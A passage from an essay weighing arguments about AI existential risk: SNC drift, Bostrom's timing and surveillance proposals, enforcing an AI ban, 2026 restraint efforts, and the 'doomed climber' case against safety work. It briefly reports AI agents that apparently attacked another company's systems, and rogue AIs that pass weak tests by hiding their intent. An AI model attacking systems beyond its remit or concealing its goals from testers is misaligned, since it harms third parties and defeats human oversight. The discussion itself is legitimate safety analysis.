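The acceptance reply hardly affects this calculation. Adding a 0.2 percent yearly chance that civilization kills everyone shortens the wait by only about seven months, because ordinary death is already a much larger risk. SNC might not change Bostrom's answer either if the drift were slow. If AI kept everyone healthy for 200 years and then killed them all, a person alive today could still expect to live about 186 more years instead of 40. By this measure, launching could still benefit people alive now even if SNC were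 true.

That is a good reason to doubt this way of counting. One critic pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97 percent of people today so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue for counting only existing people as the correct approach, and that it isn't his all-things-considered view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for rushing toward superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. If future generations count as well, ordinary death matters far less and the survival of civilization far more, so the acceptance reply becomes important again.

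Bostrom's models also allow for never launching if the risk is extremely high and safety work hardly reduces it. SNC's defenders believe both conditions hold, so they disagree with him mainly about the facts. His practical advice is to move quickly toward AGI and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it, when researchers have the finished system to test. A pause of a few months might expose a system that was already hostile, but SNC is about what the system would become after generations of replacing its own parts, which the pause couldn't show.

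### Governing a vulnerable world

In his 2019 paper on the vulnerable world, Bostrom considered four ways to make civilization less fragile: restricting dangerous technologies, reducing the number of people who want to cause harm, policing everyone closely enough to stop a lone attacker, and creating a global authority that can settle disputes between countries. He doubted that the first two would be enough. To illustrate what the third might require, he imagined everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, while AI flags suspicious behavior for human officers. He didn't recommend building this now.

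Surveillance of that kind could stop someone from making a virus in a garage. It would do much less about eroding soil or drifting machinery, because those problems have no attacker to catch. A global authority would suit them better because it could bind every competitor at once, as the ozone treaty did.

Anyone who controlled such a system could use it to hold power indefinitely, and a permanent worldwide tyranny might be nearly as bad as the disasters the system was meant to prevent. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom lists a shift toward totalitarianism among the ways that enforcing a pause on AI could backfire. People who fear both tyranny and black balls have to decide which is more likely, and those who firmly believe that civilization is otherwise doomed are tempted to accept almost any amount of surveillance.

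### Whether an uncontrollable civilization could keep a ban

A permanent ban on AI is itself a control system. Inspectors have to find large computing centers and work out what the operators are doing with them, and governments have to shut down the illegal ones. Any company or country that cheats could gain an advantage over the rest, so each has an incentive to look for gaps in the rules. If no system can hold out against this competitive pressure, the ban will fail too.

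A ban on self-sufficient AI would have to be almost as reliable as the restraint that Ellen demanded of machines. The ozone layer could withstand several years of illegal CFC-11 production, but several years of a secret AI project might be fatal. To have an even chance of lasting 500 years, a ban could have no more than about a 0.14 percent chance of failing each year.

Bostrom describes two ways the task could get harder. A ban might drive the work into secret programs or into the least cooperative countries. And if chips and algorithms kept improving, dangerous systems might eventually run on consumer hardware, where inspectors couldn't find them.

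The necessity form doesn't strictly contradict a ban. People might keep AI illegal for 500 years and then destroy themselves with something else. If civilization is going to end anyway, the ban only has to last as long as civilization does. It would then be a way to gain time, as in case 3, and its supporters should be able to say how much time they expect it to gain.

Landry's better answer is that it is easier not to start something than to control it afterwards. He told Rutt that market forces push people toward AGI because so many of them believe it would solve their problems. If they stopped believing this, much of the pressure would disappear. Regulators can also count the chips in a warehouse without predicting what a superintelligence would do. So a ban may well require less control than an AI does.

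But this answer assumes that people can give up one of the most tempting technologies ever invented. If they can, they could probably also limit carbon emissions or dangerous viruses, which fewer people want. Those who call for a permanent ban therefore have good reason to prefer the tendency or forecast form to the necessity form.

### Restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of how much control people have. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for somewhat longer, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused after finding that its own agents had probably attacked another company's systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive agreed with its main point. At the end of that month, the heads of six technology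 companies signed a voluntary, legally nonbinding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

These steps show that competing companies can hold back, at least briefly. But the training pause followed a visible incident, while SNC predicts a slow drift with no obvious incident to react to. The company that paused also decided when to start again. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

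Governments have made some progress since then. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to have a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. It adds that President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

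Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

This is a promising start on the first step of a control loop, because a government can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. But the two countries haven't agreed to limit how capable AI becomes. A promise about military software is also hard to verify, since inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

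The rivalry also continued during the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China objected. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, an analyst said farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The chip rules show that a government can try to restrict the hardware that advanced AI depends on. A ban would need the same tool, but the two countries would have to use it together, and so far the United States is using it against China.

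The record for 2026 fits the tendency form well, because people noticed a danger, talked about it and took small steps while continuing to compete. None of this is evidence that stronger agreements are impossible, but a permanent ban would need far more cooperation than either government has offered.

### The doomed climber

If failure is certain, even ordinary safety work may be a mistake. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne introduce this argument in *AI Safety* with a rock climber who is sure to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she will break a few bones. With the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls, and the fall will kill her. A friend who knew this would refuse to give her the chalk.

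Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly have a serious safety failure, such as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to find the false premise. They don't object to measures that don't make a thing more dangerous later, such as sterilizing surgical instruments.

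Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. The first, from an optimist, denies the first premise and says that safety can improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety takes great precision while causing damage takes none. They add that even if safety kept pace with danger, a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI was powerful enough. The second reply is to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, but they think this faces the same problems.

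The third reply is to look beyond the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first disaster will then be the larger attack on the town.

A small early disaster makes the world better overall only if it helps to prevent a larger one. The second premise leaves out the possibility that safety measures could also help to prevent the larger one. Suppose a small AI disaster would kill 10,000 people and have a 10 percent chance of frightening everyone into stopping. If they don't stop, a later disaster will kill 10 million. Without safety measures, the expected number of deaths is about 9 million. If safety measures prevent the small disaster but can't affect the large one, the expected number is 10 million, and the argument against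 safety work holds. But if they also have a 20 percent chance of preventing the large disaster, the number falls to 8 million. So safety work is worthwhile if it is more likely to prevent the large disaster than the small disaster is to make people stop.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen whatever people do, and that destroying the village might lead to better protection for the town. This is reasonable, but someone who believes the necessity form can't give this reply, because on that view ruin is coming whatever people do. For that person, the case of the terrorist fits perfectly, and saving lives along the way is right unless it brings the end closer. Cappelen and colleagues think it might, since AI that seems safe would attract more money and develop faster. Binder similarly worries that spreading safety techniques could encourage selfish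 developers to launch sooner.

WillPetillo describes another way safety work could backfire. Companies might do just enough testing to catch crude, incompetent rogue AIs, which are the least dangerous. The rogue AIs that passed would be the most cautious and intelligent, and the public would never see the failures that might have alarmed it. This is an argument against weak and secretive testing. If companies had to publish what their tests found, people could learn from small failures without anyone dying.

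If civilization is certain to fall, then vaccines, arms control and even a ban on AI might make the fall worse by letting civilization grow larger and more heavily armed first, just as chalk helps a doomed climber get higher before falling. But a few more centuries of civilization, unlike a climber's few more minutes on a cliff, would be worth a great deal to the billions of people who lived in them.

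Someone could still conclude that civilization should collapse now, while humanity could survive it. That would mean causing perhaps billions of deaths to prevent a worse disaster later. Only near-certainty that the worse disaster was coming could begin to justify those deaths, and neither SNC nor the evidence about civilization provides anything close to near-certainty.
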